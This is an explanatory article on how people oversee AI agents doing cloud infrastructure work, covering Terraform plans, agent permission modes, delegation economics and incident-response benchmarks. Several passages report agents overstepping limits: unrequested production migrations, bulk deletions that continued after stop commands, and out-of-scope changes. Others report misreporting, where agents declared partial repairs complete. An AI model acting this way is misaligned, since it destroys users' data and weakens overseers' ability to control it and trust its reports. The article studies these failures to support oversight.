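# Human oversight of infrastructure work done by AI agents: who decides, who executes, and how far a supervising person can be relied on

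## What is infrastructure work, and how does an AI agent carry it out?

In computing, infrastructure means the servers, databases, networks and cloud accounts that other software runs on. Organisations rent much of it from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and employ engineers to build, change and maintain it. Some of those engineers now hand part of the job to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by running commands or calling other software. An agent usually works under a supervisor, the person responsible for directing it, approving what it proposes or stopping it.

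### The work

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) divides infrastructure work into provisioning (creating and connecting servers, networks and storage), updating what already exists, and monitoring. Engineers use more specific terms for most of this work. A configuration change alters a setting on a running system. Deployment puts a new version of a program into service. A migration moves data to another system or changes how a database arranges it, and a backup is a copy kept in case something goes wrong. Incident response means finding out why a live system has failed or slowed down, and repairing it. Engineers also take turns being on call, which means answering alerts at any hour for a set period.

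Engineers use "production" to mean the live systems and data that real users depend on. Many teams also keep test copies, where a mistake does little harm beyond lost time, and AWS recommends trying any database change on a test copy first. The two can look almost identical to an engineer at the keyboard, because the same commands work on both and sometimes only a name or the logged-in account differs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the AI company's programming agent, lists mistaking a shared resource for a test one among the reasons agents do damage.

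An agent can reach a cloud by the same routes as a person: program code that calls the provider's libraries, typed commands, clicks in a web portal, or infrastructure as code. All of them end in the same calls to the provider's interface, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a deletion has the same effect whichever route the agent uses. With infrastructure as code, though, the engineer writes files that describe what should exist, and a tool works out what to create, change or delete to match them. The tool can list these changes before making them, which gives a supervisor something to approve.

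### Enlarging a database

Suppose an online shop's order database is nearly full, and an engineer asks an agent to raise its storage from 5 to 10 gigabytes. The shop rents the database from AWS and manages it with Terraform, the leading infrastructure-as-code tool. *Manage AWS RDS instances*, a tutorial from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, shows how to make the same change by hand and includes the messages Terraform prints.

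The agent starts by reading the configuration, the file where the team describes the database's name, machine size, software version and storage. It then changes one number in that file, but this does not affect the database yet.

Next the agent runs `terraform plan`. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform reads the current state of the real objects, compares it with the configuration, and lists the changes needed to make the objects match. Here the plan has one entry, which changes storage from 5 to 10 and notes that Terraform will update the database "in-place". The plan ends with a count of 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy. The words "in-place" matter because even a small edit can make Terraform replace an object instead of updating it. Yang and colleagues describe a virtual machine whose owner changes one word, switching it from the "standard" type to the "spot"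 type, and Terraform destroys the machine and creates another. If Terraform replaced a database this way, the new one would be empty until someone restored the data.

After the supervisor reads and approves the plan, the agent runs `terraform apply` to make the change. How far that approval can be relied on depends on how the agent and Terraform are set up. By default, Terraform requires someone to type "yes" before it applies a plan, but an agent at the terminal can type that itself, so the pause for human approval has to come from the agent's own permission settings. `apply` also creates a new plan by default when it starts. If a colleague has changed something since the agent showed the supervisor an earlier plan, the outcome may differ from what the supervisor approved. HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* explains how to prevent this by saving the plan to a file and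 applying that file, which limits Terraform to those exact changes.

To apply any change, the agent needs a credential, which is a key, password or other proof of identity that the provider accepts and that carries certain permissions. The provider carries out whatever the credential permits and cannot check whether a supervisor agreed. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, a product for running cloud systems (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live systems running), has separate settings for whether the agent must ask for approval and what it can access. The agent can act only when both allow it. An agent with read-only access can use an administrator's permissions for a single operation, after which, according to Microsoft, it returns to its own identity and keeps none of that access. Terraform stores the database's main password in plain text in its state file, the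 record it keeps of what exists, so an agent that is only allowed to read the team's files may already have that password.

After the supervisor approves the change, Terraform prints "Apply complete!" and reports one resource changed. But the database still has 5 gigabytes, and a second `terraform plan` shows the same difference as before, because AWS delays changes that might slow or interrupt a database until the next scheduled maintenance window. An agent that reported success based on the first message would be wrong, so checking the outcome is a separate step. The supervisor can wait for the window or have the agent add an instruction to apply the change immediately, which HashiCorp warns can lead to unexpected reboots and downtime. The job is done only when a further plan reports no changes.

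AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether customers would notice a storage increase, so a conscientious supervisor who checked it would come away less certain than before. *Scaling up DB instance storage* states that enlarging storage usually causes no outage, but further down the same page it states that an immediate outage occurs when the changes take effect. *Settings for DB instances* states that there is no downtime, but that performance may be slower.

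Suppose the 10 was a typing error. Rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier condition, would take more than changing the number back, though people new to infrastructure as code often expect that to be enough. AWS lets customers increase this storage but never reduce it, and no one can cancel the change once it has started. AWS says the way to undo it is to restore a backup to a new database with the original storage. The shop would then have to point its programs at the new database and recover any orders that arrived after the backup.

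Reversibility is how completely and easily one can return to the earlier condition. It is separate from blast radius, which is how much would be damaged if the action turned out to be wrong. Enlarging storage by five gigabytes too many is hard to reverse, but the blast radius is tiny and nobody would bother to undo it. The effects of restarting a busy production service pass within a minute, but every customer is affected in the meantime. Deleting the order database along with its backups is hard to reverse and has a large blast radius.

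People often can't tell from a command alone how much of a system it could disrupt. Changing the hours of an AWS database's maintenance window, for example, normally causes no downtime. But if the new window includes the current time, AWS immediately applies all pending changes, including any that take the database offline.

### When the record is wrong

`terraform destroy` deletes everything that Terraform manages from a given folder. At the end of HashiCorp's tutorial, the command displays a plan to destroy 15 resources and the warning "There is no undo". The user confirms by typing "yes", just as they did to enlarge the disk.

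Backups only partly protect against this. AWS automatically backs up a database and keeps the backups for a number of days that the customer chooses; setting the number to zero turns them off. The customer can also switch on deletion protection, which blocks requests to delete the database. But when CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool, deletes or replaces a database during an update, it also deletes the automated snapshots and keeps only those that someone took manually, according to AWS's *class CfnDBInstance (construct)*.

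Terraform uses its state file to decide what to delete. The file links each entry in the configuration to one real object, so an entry called "foo" might correspond to the server that AWS knows as i-abcd1234. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform needs this file because, once an engineer removes an entry from the configuration, only the state file still shows that Terraform made the object. Terraform lists for destruction any object that is in the state file but missing from the configuration, so engineers normally delete an object by removing its entry.

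A plan can also look right and destroy the wrong things. Suppose an agent is clearing away a test system, and its working folder contains an old state file that lists production objects. Terraform checks that each listed object exists, finds no match for it in the test configuration, and proposes to delete it. The plan follows correctly from the state file, but the state file is wrong. If the supervisor expected about fifteen test objects to go, a count of 15 to destroy will seem reassuring. The names may not reveal the mistake either, since teams tend to use the same ones in test and production. An identifier like i-abcd1234 or the account number would reveal it, but only if someone recognised it.

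Terraform refreshes its record before each plan, but this gives no protection here because the refresh updates the details of the listed objects and cannot check whether they belong on the list. Large organisations often switch the refresh off because querying thousands of objects takes too long. They then treat the stored copy as accurate, although HashiCorp cautions that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. A missing state file causes the opposite mistake. Pulumi, which makes a rival tool, explains in *What Is Terraform State?* that Terraform then cannot distinguish a resource it needs to create from one that already exists. A plan to build a second copy of everything therefore looks just like a plan for a new installation.

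HashiCorp advises teams to keep one shared state file in a remote store, with a lock so that two people cannot run Terraform at the same time. To approve a plan, a supervisor therefore needs to know which state file it came from and whether that file is current, neither of which is in the list of changes.

### What an agent may do without asking

A person is in the loop when the agent waits for approval before acting, and on the loop when the agent acts while the person watches and can intervene. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a mode for each. In Review mode, it might propose restarting a production service, note that this may mean 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and show buttons to approve or deny. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the service and then reports that it has done so. The term "on the loop" slightly overstates the person's control in this mode, because someone who learns of a restart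 afterwards can intervene only in what comes next.

General-purpose agents offer a finer choice of settings. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* covers Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* covers Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. By default, Codex also runs commands inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can access. The two agents' settings have different names but fall into the same four groups.

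| Setting | What happens | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The agent reads freely and stops for approval before most other actions | Manual | Read-only sandbox |
| Allow listed commands | Commands on a list run; the agent asks about the rest, or software refuses them | Allow rules, or "dontAsk" mode, which refuses the rest | "untrusted" policy, which asks about the rest |
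| Automated check | A second AI model reviews actions in place of the person | Auto mode | "auto_review", for requests that would otherwise go to the user |
| No checks | Nearly everything runs at once | "bypassPermissions" mode | Full access with the "never" policy |

It is hard to predict how the automated check would treat the database job. By default, Claude Code's checking model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, blocks production deployments and migrations, changes to shared infrastructure, `terraform destroy`, and the application of any plan that destroys resources. Enlarging the database destroys nothing, so the outcome would depend on whether the classifier treats the database as shared or protected. The classifier also has less information than a person would, because Claude Code withholds command output, including Terraform plans, to prevent hostile text in a file from influencing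 it. Unless the organisation adds a component that passes this output on, the classifier has to infer what an `apply` will do from the user's messages and the agent's earlier commands. Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

As of September 2026, Claude Code starts in auto mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. It starts in Manual mode on Enterprise plans and for customers who use it through an API key or a cloud provider. Individuals and smaller teams are therefore more likely to have an agent that acts without asking them, unless they change the setting.

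Microsoft sells its agent to organisations that run their systems on Azure, with two levels of access called Reader and Privileged. A Reader agent can observe, but needs approval to borrow someone's permissions before it can change anything. With enough permission, the agent can carry out any action available in Azure's command-line tool, on both production and test systems. It can also connect to other providers, and Microsoft says that connections to Google Cloud begin with read access. The company recommends Review mode for production incidents, and suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks before letting it handle familiar cases alone. However, Microsoft's table of defaults lists incident response plans as starting in Autonomous mode, so a customer who accepts the defaults may get the opposite of what the company recommends.

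Product documentation of this sort shows what customers can switch on, but not how many do. Firmer evidence comes from one AI company, Anthropic, which keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour in internal use. In one entry, an agent attempted migrations on a production database on its own initiative, in a way its user had not intended.

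## What does it mean for a person to keep the decision?

A decision about a live system has several parts, and a person can hand some of them to an agent while keeping others. Economists worked out a useful division long before AI agents existed. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how large companies survive when the managers who run them bear little of the gain or loss from their own decisions. They split a decision into four steps:

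- Initiation is coming up with a proposal.
- Ratification is choosing which proposals to carry out.
- Implementation is carrying them out.
- Monitoring is measuring how well the people involved performed, and rewarding them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation together "decision management", and ratification and monitoring together "decision control". They argue that large organisations survive partly because nobody has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. The people who propose and execute decisions are those with detailed knowledge that would be hard to pass on. Since these people would not bear most of the losses from their mistakes, someone else ratifies and monitors their decisions. The owner of a small firm can handle all four steps herself, because she loses her own money if she decides badly.

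Fama and Jensen were writing about people, but their reasoning applies fairly well to AI agents. The agent has read the configuration and the logs, which the supervisor may not have done, and that is a reason to let it propose and execute. It also loses nothing if the shop's order database disappears, which is an equally good reason to keep ratification and monitoring with somebody else.

Permission settings differ mainly in who gives approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computing jobs that has a more cautious setting than the four groups in Claude Code and Codex. In this "assist" setting, the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, and the user applies them.

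| Setting | Who proposes | Who ratifies | Who carries it out | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| Ask every time | Agent | Person, for most actions | Agent | Person, often from the agent's own report |
| Allow listed commands | Agent | Person, in advance for the listed commands | Agent | Person, often from the agent's own report |
| Automated check | Agent | A second AI model | Agent | Person, if anyone reads the record |
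| No checks | Agent | Nobody | Agent | Person, if anyone reads the record |

In every row the person sets the task, so she initiates the work in a broad sense, but the agent comes up with the specific changes. Switching on an automated check can look like a small adjustment because so little else changes. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex keeps the same sandbox, approval policy, and file and network limits, but a reviewer agent takes over the eligible requests.

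A person's approval can also cover more than the action on the screen. Anthropic describes Claude Code's Manual mode in one place as reviewing every action and in another as asking at the first use of each tool. If the second description applies, one click approves later actions that nobody has seen yet. Some requests never reach the person. Anthropic tells developers who write their own approval step that in certain modes Claude Code can approve calls before that step runs.

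Monitoring an agent differs from monitoring an employee because nobody can pay an agent a bonus or dismiss it. The nearest equivalent is to widen or withdraw its access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes withdrawing access automatically, by cancelling an agent's credentials when its reputation score drops suddenly or a detection system flags suspicious behaviour.

The choice of setting governs all these steps, and a supervisor who loses control of that choice may lose control of the rest. On the PegasusAI platform, the agent can edit files in the user's project without asking but must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory. The designers require this because an agent that could write to its own configuration without asking could change its permissions.

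### The right to decide and control over what happens

A person can approve every proposal and still have little influence on the results. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their examples include shareholders with limited control over their board and top executives who often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

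The paper models a principal, who holds the formal right to decide, and a subordinate who works for her. (It calls the subordinate an "agent", the economist's word for anyone who acts on another's behalf.) They have several possible projects, which all look alike until someone investigates. The principal has probability *E* of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort, but effort is burdensome.

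If the principal learns the answer, she picks the project that suits her best, worth *B* to her. If she doesn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because picking blindly could turn out much worse. The subordinate proposes the project that suits him, which is worth a fraction α of *B* to her on average. The closer their interests, the nearer α is to 1. Her expected payoff is therefore

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − the cost of her effort.

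With an AI agent, the supervisor is the principal and the agent is the subordinate. Suppose the supervisor has a 0.2 probability of knowing enough to judge a proposed change, and the agent has a 0.9 probability. The supervisor settles 20% of cases. In the other 80% she goes along with the agent, which knows enough to settle 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all cases. In the remaining 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, neither knows enough. The supervisor has the formal right to decide every case, and her name is on every approval.

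The same formula explains why a sensible supervisor might let this happen. Each unit of added probability that she learns the answer is worth (1 − α*e*) × *B* to her. If α is 0.9, that value is 0.55*B* with an agent that knows the answer half the time, but only 0.19*B* with one that knows it 90% of the time. So as agents improve, a supervisor has less reason to look closely, even if she is conscientious and her time is no more valuable than before.

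Aghion and Tirole find two other factors that contribute to this. A principal with many subordinates learns less about what each is doing, and a principal facing an urgent decision is more likely to rubber-stamp it. An on-call engineer supervising several agents while a shop has stopped taking orders is in both situations.

Applying this model to AI agents is an interpretation, and the probabilities in the example are invented. The model fits worst in the 8% of cases where the subordinate knows nothing. In the model, at least one project would hurt him badly, so in those cases he prefers to admit his ignorance and recommend doing nothing, which is harmless. An AI agent has no such stake and may propose a change just as confidently when it has no basis for one. The supervisor would then accept 80 of every 100 proposals on trust, and she could not tell which 8 of them had no basis. *AI Agents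 Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the forms this takes: agents use real tools with the wrong settings, misreport what a tool returned, and give accounts of their own work that conceal failures.

The model also assumes that people work harder when they expect their boss to leave them alone. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that the best organisations always overload their managers somewhat, because an overloaded manager cannot interfere much. There is no obvious reason to think an AI agent investigates more thoroughly when it expects less interference. Without that benefit, overloading its supervisor only reduces her control.

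More encouragingly, one of the paper's footnotes explains that a principal who knows nothing can still use her formal right to decide if information is "hard", meaning she can verify it without effort once someone shows it to her. She can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. A supervisor who doesn't follow the details of a database migration can similarly insist on a plan that shows "0 to destroy", the number of the account it applies to, and proof that someone has successfully restored the latest backup. An agent's written assurance that the change is safe is "soft" information, which she cannot check. A Terraform plan is harder information, although a wrong state file can still make it misleading.

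### Where the supervisor's information comes from

How often a supervisor knows enough to judge depends partly on how much of the investigation she has handed over. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

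Suppose the shop's website has become slow. Acquiring information means collecting logs and measurements, and analysing it might mean finding that the database's disk is nearly full. Selecting a decision means choosing to enlarge the disk and leave old records alone, and the action is running `terraform apply`.

Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale of automation for decisions and actions. Near the bottom, the computer offers a full set of options and the person chooses. At level 5, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person. An approval button is therefore at level 5, and the Autonomous mode in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is at level 7.

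Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to consider first how automation affects a person's workload, awareness of the situation, skills and tendency to trust the machine too much, and then how reliable the automation is and how harmful its mistakes would be. They accept a high degree of automation for acquiring and analysing information if it is reliable, but would highly automate decisions only in situations with little risk.

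Most agents already follow the first half of this advice. To keep diagnosis fast, the PegasusAI platform lets its agent read logs and documentation without approval, even in the setting that requires approval for riskier actions. It seems reasonable to let an agent do all the reading as long as a person makes the choice.

But the choice is then only as independent as the information behind it. If the agent overlooked a faulty query that was filling the disk, the supervisor will see a well-argued case for a bigger disk, which she can approve or refuse. If she refuses, nothing on the screen suggests what to do instead. Seeing the agent's answer first also makes her more likely to notice facts that agree with it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, discuss showing people a system's output only after they have formed their own view. In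 infrastructure work, the supervisor would look at the graphs before reading the agent's diagnosis, which would lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

### One click and the four conditions

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They think a supervisor needs four things to do this: causal power, epistemic access (enough information about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

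Suppose an agent asks at three in the morning for permission to run a migration on the order database. The on-call engineer's phone shows a one-line description and buttons to approve or deny.

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. The deny button gives the engineer this power if the agent waits for her answer and has no other way to proceed. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to do something, like a stop button that doesn't work. In infrastructure work, the engineer's click controls less than she thinks if the agent can answer Terraform's confirmation question itself, or if `apply` creates a new plan after she has approved an older one.

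Stopping an agent that has started can be harder still. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent access to her email. When it began deleting messages in bulk, she sent it stop commands from her phone, but it kept going until she terminated the process by hand. Even a stop that works may not be safe, since interrupting a database migration can leave the database in a state that neither the old nor the new version of a program can use.

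Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what effect intervening would have. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge. One line of text may be enough for restarting a named test server, but it is far too little for the migration, because the engineer can't tell from it how long the database will be locked or whether the change destroys a column that another program still reads.

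A longer message would only partly help. Mitchell and colleagues point out that for each approval, a person must judge the step as an expert, anticipate unintended results, and keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan and all its earlier actions. They report that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. This saves time, but an agent can depart from its plan.

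Tiredness and alcohol can undermine a supervisor's self-control, which Sterz and colleagues define as being able to decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through. They say it can be lost through severe sleep deprivation, the influence of substances, or work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An engineer who has just woken up, or who was drinking when the alert came, may have a working deny button, a full explanation on the screen and good intentions, and still lack self-control. Her approval looks the same in the log as anyone else's. If she is exhausted, she is also less likely to open the plan and read it, so she may know less about what she is approving.

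Habit is a less clear case. Sterz and colleagues count a supervisor who presses a stop button by reflex as self-controlled, because they regard this as a real split-second decision, though they admit that others might call it instinct. Someone who approves the fortieth request of the evening within half a second has acted just as fast. On their definition, whether she is self-controlled depends on whether she could still have chosen to refuse. An observer couldn't tell, and she might not be sure herself.

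Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other interests. A supervisor can fall short of this without being malicious. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the person supervising an agent is usually also the person using it, so the engineer who is meant to stop a risky migration also wants to finish it. Her employer may add to the pressure. Huang reports that Amazon set an internal target for engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work, which could discourage them from rejecting what the tool proposes.

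Requiring a supervising engineer to explain her decisions could help or hurt. People who expect to justify a decision may pay more attention to it. But Sterz and colleagues warn that a person who has to file a report whenever she overrules the system may let through things she would otherwise have stopped. If a team asks engineers for a written reason only when they click "deny", approving is easier than denying.

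So the three-in-the-morning click probably fails on knowledge, may well fail on self-control, and could fail on the other two, depending on how the company has set things up. The same click would pass easily if it approved a restart on a test system during working hours. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough in a given setting. They based their conditions on argument, so we can use them to find weak points but not to predict how often a supervisor will catch a bad action.

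They also affect who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for something only if they had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control with respect to it. By that standard, an engineer who approved the migration but had no realistic way of knowing what it would do is not morally responsible for the damage, though she may still be legally responsible.

### Approved steps, unapproved results

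An agent's work often consists of dozens of actions, and a supervisor competent to judge each one could still miss their combined effect. Huang argues that oversight of agents tends to operate at the wrong level. People authorise a task in ordinary language, such as "build a database", and software checks individual operations, such as whether the agent may run a particular command. Nothing checks the outcome, which is where the harm appears. Huang imagines a record of forty-seven approvals that doesn't show what they were leading to.

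Suppose an engineer asks an agent to reduce the shop's cloud bill. The agent proposes deleting some old manual snapshots that the shop pays to store, and she agrees because AWS backs up the order database automatically every day. A week later, it asks to turn off deletion protection so that it can reorganise some resources, and she agrees again. Then it proposes a cheaper configuration, which CloudFormation can apply only by replacing the database. She approves, relying on the automatic backups. But CloudFormation deletes those along with the old database, and the manual snapshots are already gone. The shop loses its orders even though she had a sensible reason for every approval.

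The argument's logic is sound, because a reviewer can see that no backup is left only by looking at the whole series of steps. Huang's cases support it less well. In one, Amazon's coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. In another, an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted 1,206 executive records from an entrepreneur's database. Huang attributes the Replit loss to many unchallenged operations in sequence, but deleting records or an environment is also a single operation of the kind approval prompts are meant to catch. A person who saw either request and understood it could have refused. The cases show the danger of leaving one destructive step unchecked at least as clearly as they show how harmless steps can add up to harm.

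People often delegate steps without giving up the decision. When a company's board approves a new warehouse, it doesn't approve each delivery of bricks, but the decision to build is still the board's. Ratification, in Fama and Jensen's sense, is a choice among proposals, and a proposal can be as large as a whole project. Aghion and Tirole also distinguish rubber-stamping, where a superior goes along because she doesn't know enough to object, from forbearance, where she deliberately stays out of matters that are unimportant to her and keeps her authority for the important ones. The two may look identical from outside, since the subordinate gets his way in both.

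*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive operation or extends the grant. Someone who approves a goal and its limits is making a grant. If she understands what the agent could do within those limits and accepts all of it, she has made a real decision, perhaps a better one than she would make by answering forty-seven prompts.

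How much the reply proves depends on what the engineer approved. Huang, drawing on *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggests that an instruction whose expected outcome nobody can formally specify is really a licence. "Reduce the cloud bill" is a licence because it doesn't specify which losses would be acceptable. An infrastructure-as-code configuration is a formal specification, but it describes the database and not the orders stored in it. An empty replacement of the right size, type and name would match the configuration, and the next `terraform plan` would show no changes. So the engineer has to approve limits as well as a goal, for instance that the agent may not replace the database and must keep at least one backup that someone has successfully restored.

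Limits like these concern the agent's authority, which is separate from whether its judgement is correct. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) points out that a model can be certain about a decision it has no right to make. An agent might be correct that replacing the database is the cheapest fix, but the engineer would still have to decide whether the saving was worth the risk.

The limits also have to hold while the agent works. The Meta researcher had clearly told her agent to suggest what to delete and take no action until she told it to. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped the instruction. An agent can lose a limit stated only in conversation, but it still can't delete anything if its credentials don't permit deletion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted,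 whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The study recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan.

Even with good limits, some outcomes will be unforeseen, so the engineer also needs a way to step back in. Aghion and Tirole analyse contingent delegation, in which a subordinate starts work without prior approval and the principal can review it later and reverse it at a cost. She steps in only when the loss from letting the work stand is greater than the cost of reversing it. This suits much infrastructure work, such as adding a server that someone can remove the next day. If reversal costs more than any loss it could prevent, she will never step in, and her right to review the work is worthless. Deleting the last copy of the orders is a more extreme case, because they may be impossible to recover. She has to decide on an action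 like that before the agent takes it.

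## Which parts can be left to an agent, and which need a person's judgement?

Before handing over part of her work, an engineer needs to know whether an agent can do it well and whether an agent should be making the decision at all. Agents can do more as models improve. In tests that Yang and colleagues reported in 2025, an agent using GPT-4-era models and working through Terraform succeeded in only a third of its attempts at small updates to virtual machines, such as attaching a disk or changing a machine's type. Agents now often repair faults in a running system with 45 services. The set of decisions an agent should make changes much less, because some decisions belong to people for reasons that have little to do with skill.

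### What agents manage in live systems

Agents do best when one thing is wrong and someone has told them to fix it. On SREGym, a benchmark of such tasks, the best results are 72.6% for diagnosing faults and 78.5% for repairing them. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *SRE-Marathon* that such tests are too simple. A real on-call engineer gets a stream of alerts, many of them irrelevant, has to work out whether anything is wrong, and may face several faults at once.

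Their own benchmark, from September 2026, uses three demonstration applications, each made of 11 to 41 small services, with simulated customers using them throughout. Over an hour, software introduces about sixty faults, such as defective code, wrong settings and machines that have run out of resources, at an increasing rate. About six are active at any moment, and each lasts four to twelve minutes before the software removes it. Every two minutes the agent starts up, reads the alerts so far, and has 110 seconds to investigate and act.

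For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for connecting it to the right alerts, another third for naming the faulty service and the exact cause, and the last third for repairing the fault before the software removes it. Each third counts only if the agent has earned the earlier ones. The average over all faults gives a score out of 100, which is halved if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, though no agent did.

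Tian and colleagues tried ten methods. The best, Keep-agent, scored 41.3. It groups alerts by fixed rules and prompts a model once per turn for a diagnosis and a repair. A script that uses no AI model came second with 33.5. It looks up each alert in a table and carries out the response listed there, such as restarting a program or returning it to its previous version.

Most of these points came from the first two stages. Keep-agent located 49% of the faults, but no method repaired more than 2.4% of them while they were active. The agents usually acted on the right service but chose the wrong remedy. One agent took 46 actions across its three runs, 44 of them on faults it never repaired. Some agents did harm. With one method, customers suffered about 50% more errors and delays than when nobody intervened.

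These results probably make agents look worse than they would in ordinary work. To keep costs down, the researchers used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and they deliberately set a heavier load than a typical hour in production. They did not test human engineers, who might also struggle with faults that disappear within minutes. When one of the agents faced only five faults that lasted until the end of the run, it repaired half, compared with 0.6% in the full test. These shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole gap.

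*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models in October 2026 and gave them more time. Each of the 20 tasks is a single incident, sometimes with two causes, and the agent has up to an hour. Thirteen tasks run on a Slack-like messaging application that the researchers built. The other seven run on two real open-source products, one for online shops and one for managing a business.

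A repair must satisfy two sets of checks to pass. The first measures whether the service is fast and reliable again while customers keep using it. The second restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also confirms that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data alone. An agent can't pass by emptying a queue of waiting jobs or switching off the traffic.

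GPT-6 Astra had the best result, about 65%. Across all ten models, the agents were quick to make a first correct change, after a median of 3.3 minutes, but bad at finishing. In 1,638 trials they made every change in the reference solution, yet 672 of those trials failed. About half of these failures occurred because the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, including 38 in which the agent set a database connection limit correctly and then raised it too far.

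Agents also reported success when repairs were unfinished. On the tasks with several faults, they made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials and declared the job complete in 549 of these. Longer reasoning helped little, if at all. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, which could be due to chance, and the average cost more than doubled.

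A correct diagnosis is weak evidence that the repair will be correct. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. An engineer can reasonably leave most of the searching to an agent, along with routine repairs that are easy to reverse, but she shouldn't rely on the agent's report that the work is done.

### Grounds for asking a person

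Suppose agents became much better at all of this. Some reasons for asking a person would disappear, and others would remain.

Some actions need a person's judgement because nobody can reverse them. In one SRE-Marathon run, a service had received a faulty software version, and Claude Code twice changed the wrong settings before it tried returning to the previous version. Those mistakes delayed the repair, but the agent could keep trying, which it couldn't do after deleting the wrong order database. Better agents would make that mistake less often, which weakens the case for asking a person first, but the loss would be just as large when it happened. Someone also has to accept the remaining risk, and it should be someone with the authority to take risks with the shop's orders.

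Much the same is true of a large blast radius. An agent can restart one of ten identical web servers without customers noticing, because the other nine carry on, but if it restarts the login service that all the company's products share, nobody can log in. More skilful agents would make fewer changes outside their task. In Incident-Arena, agents changed something the task did not permit in 448 of the 3,000 trials, and more than half of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. Narrower permissions would also reduce the damage, even if agents never improved. But if the login service belongs to another department, an agent working for the shop's engineers has no right to restart it, however confident it is that a restart would help.

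Unclear instructions are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clear out the old backups. "Old" could mean older than a month or older than the last audit, and she may not have noticed the ambiguity. In a study by Ji and colleagues that Fu and colleagues cite, coding agents given vague infrastructure instructions overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. A better agent would recognise the ambiguity and ask, or work out what she meant from how the team has handled backups before.

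Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, point out that having a model turn the engineer's request into precise permissions is circular. The model would be writing the rules that govern it, and a manipulated prompt could give it more power than she intended. They suggest, among other things, showing her a readable statement of what the agent may do, which she can approve, narrow or reject. This works if she knows what she wants, but if she hasn't yet decided which backups the company needs, there is no intention for an agent to discover, and she has to make the decision herself.

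An agent can also understand the request perfectly but lack a fact that nobody has recorded. For example, a server may have done almost nothing for ten weeks because the finance department uses it only to prepare the quarterly accounts, and only two people know that. Even a more capable agent would recommend deleting the server, since everything it can read suggests that it is unused. The agent has to ask someone who knows what the server is for, because an on-call engineer from another team would probably look at the same graphs and approve the deletion. Better records, such as a label on each server giving its owner and purpose, would remove the need to ask.

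Of the reasons to leave a decision to a person, the novelty of the problem is the one most likely to stop applying as agents improve. SRE-Marathon's lookup table did comparatively well on familiar alerts, but a table can't help when two products start to interfere with each other after an upgrade in a way nobody has seen before. People aren't especially good at new problems either, but an engineer can call the colleague who designed the system or decide to wait until morning. An agent's good record on familiar problems is also little evidence of how it will do on an unfamiliar one. Giving new problems to a person is a sensible precaution while agents' performance on them is uncertain, and teams should be willing to drop it as evidence accumulates.

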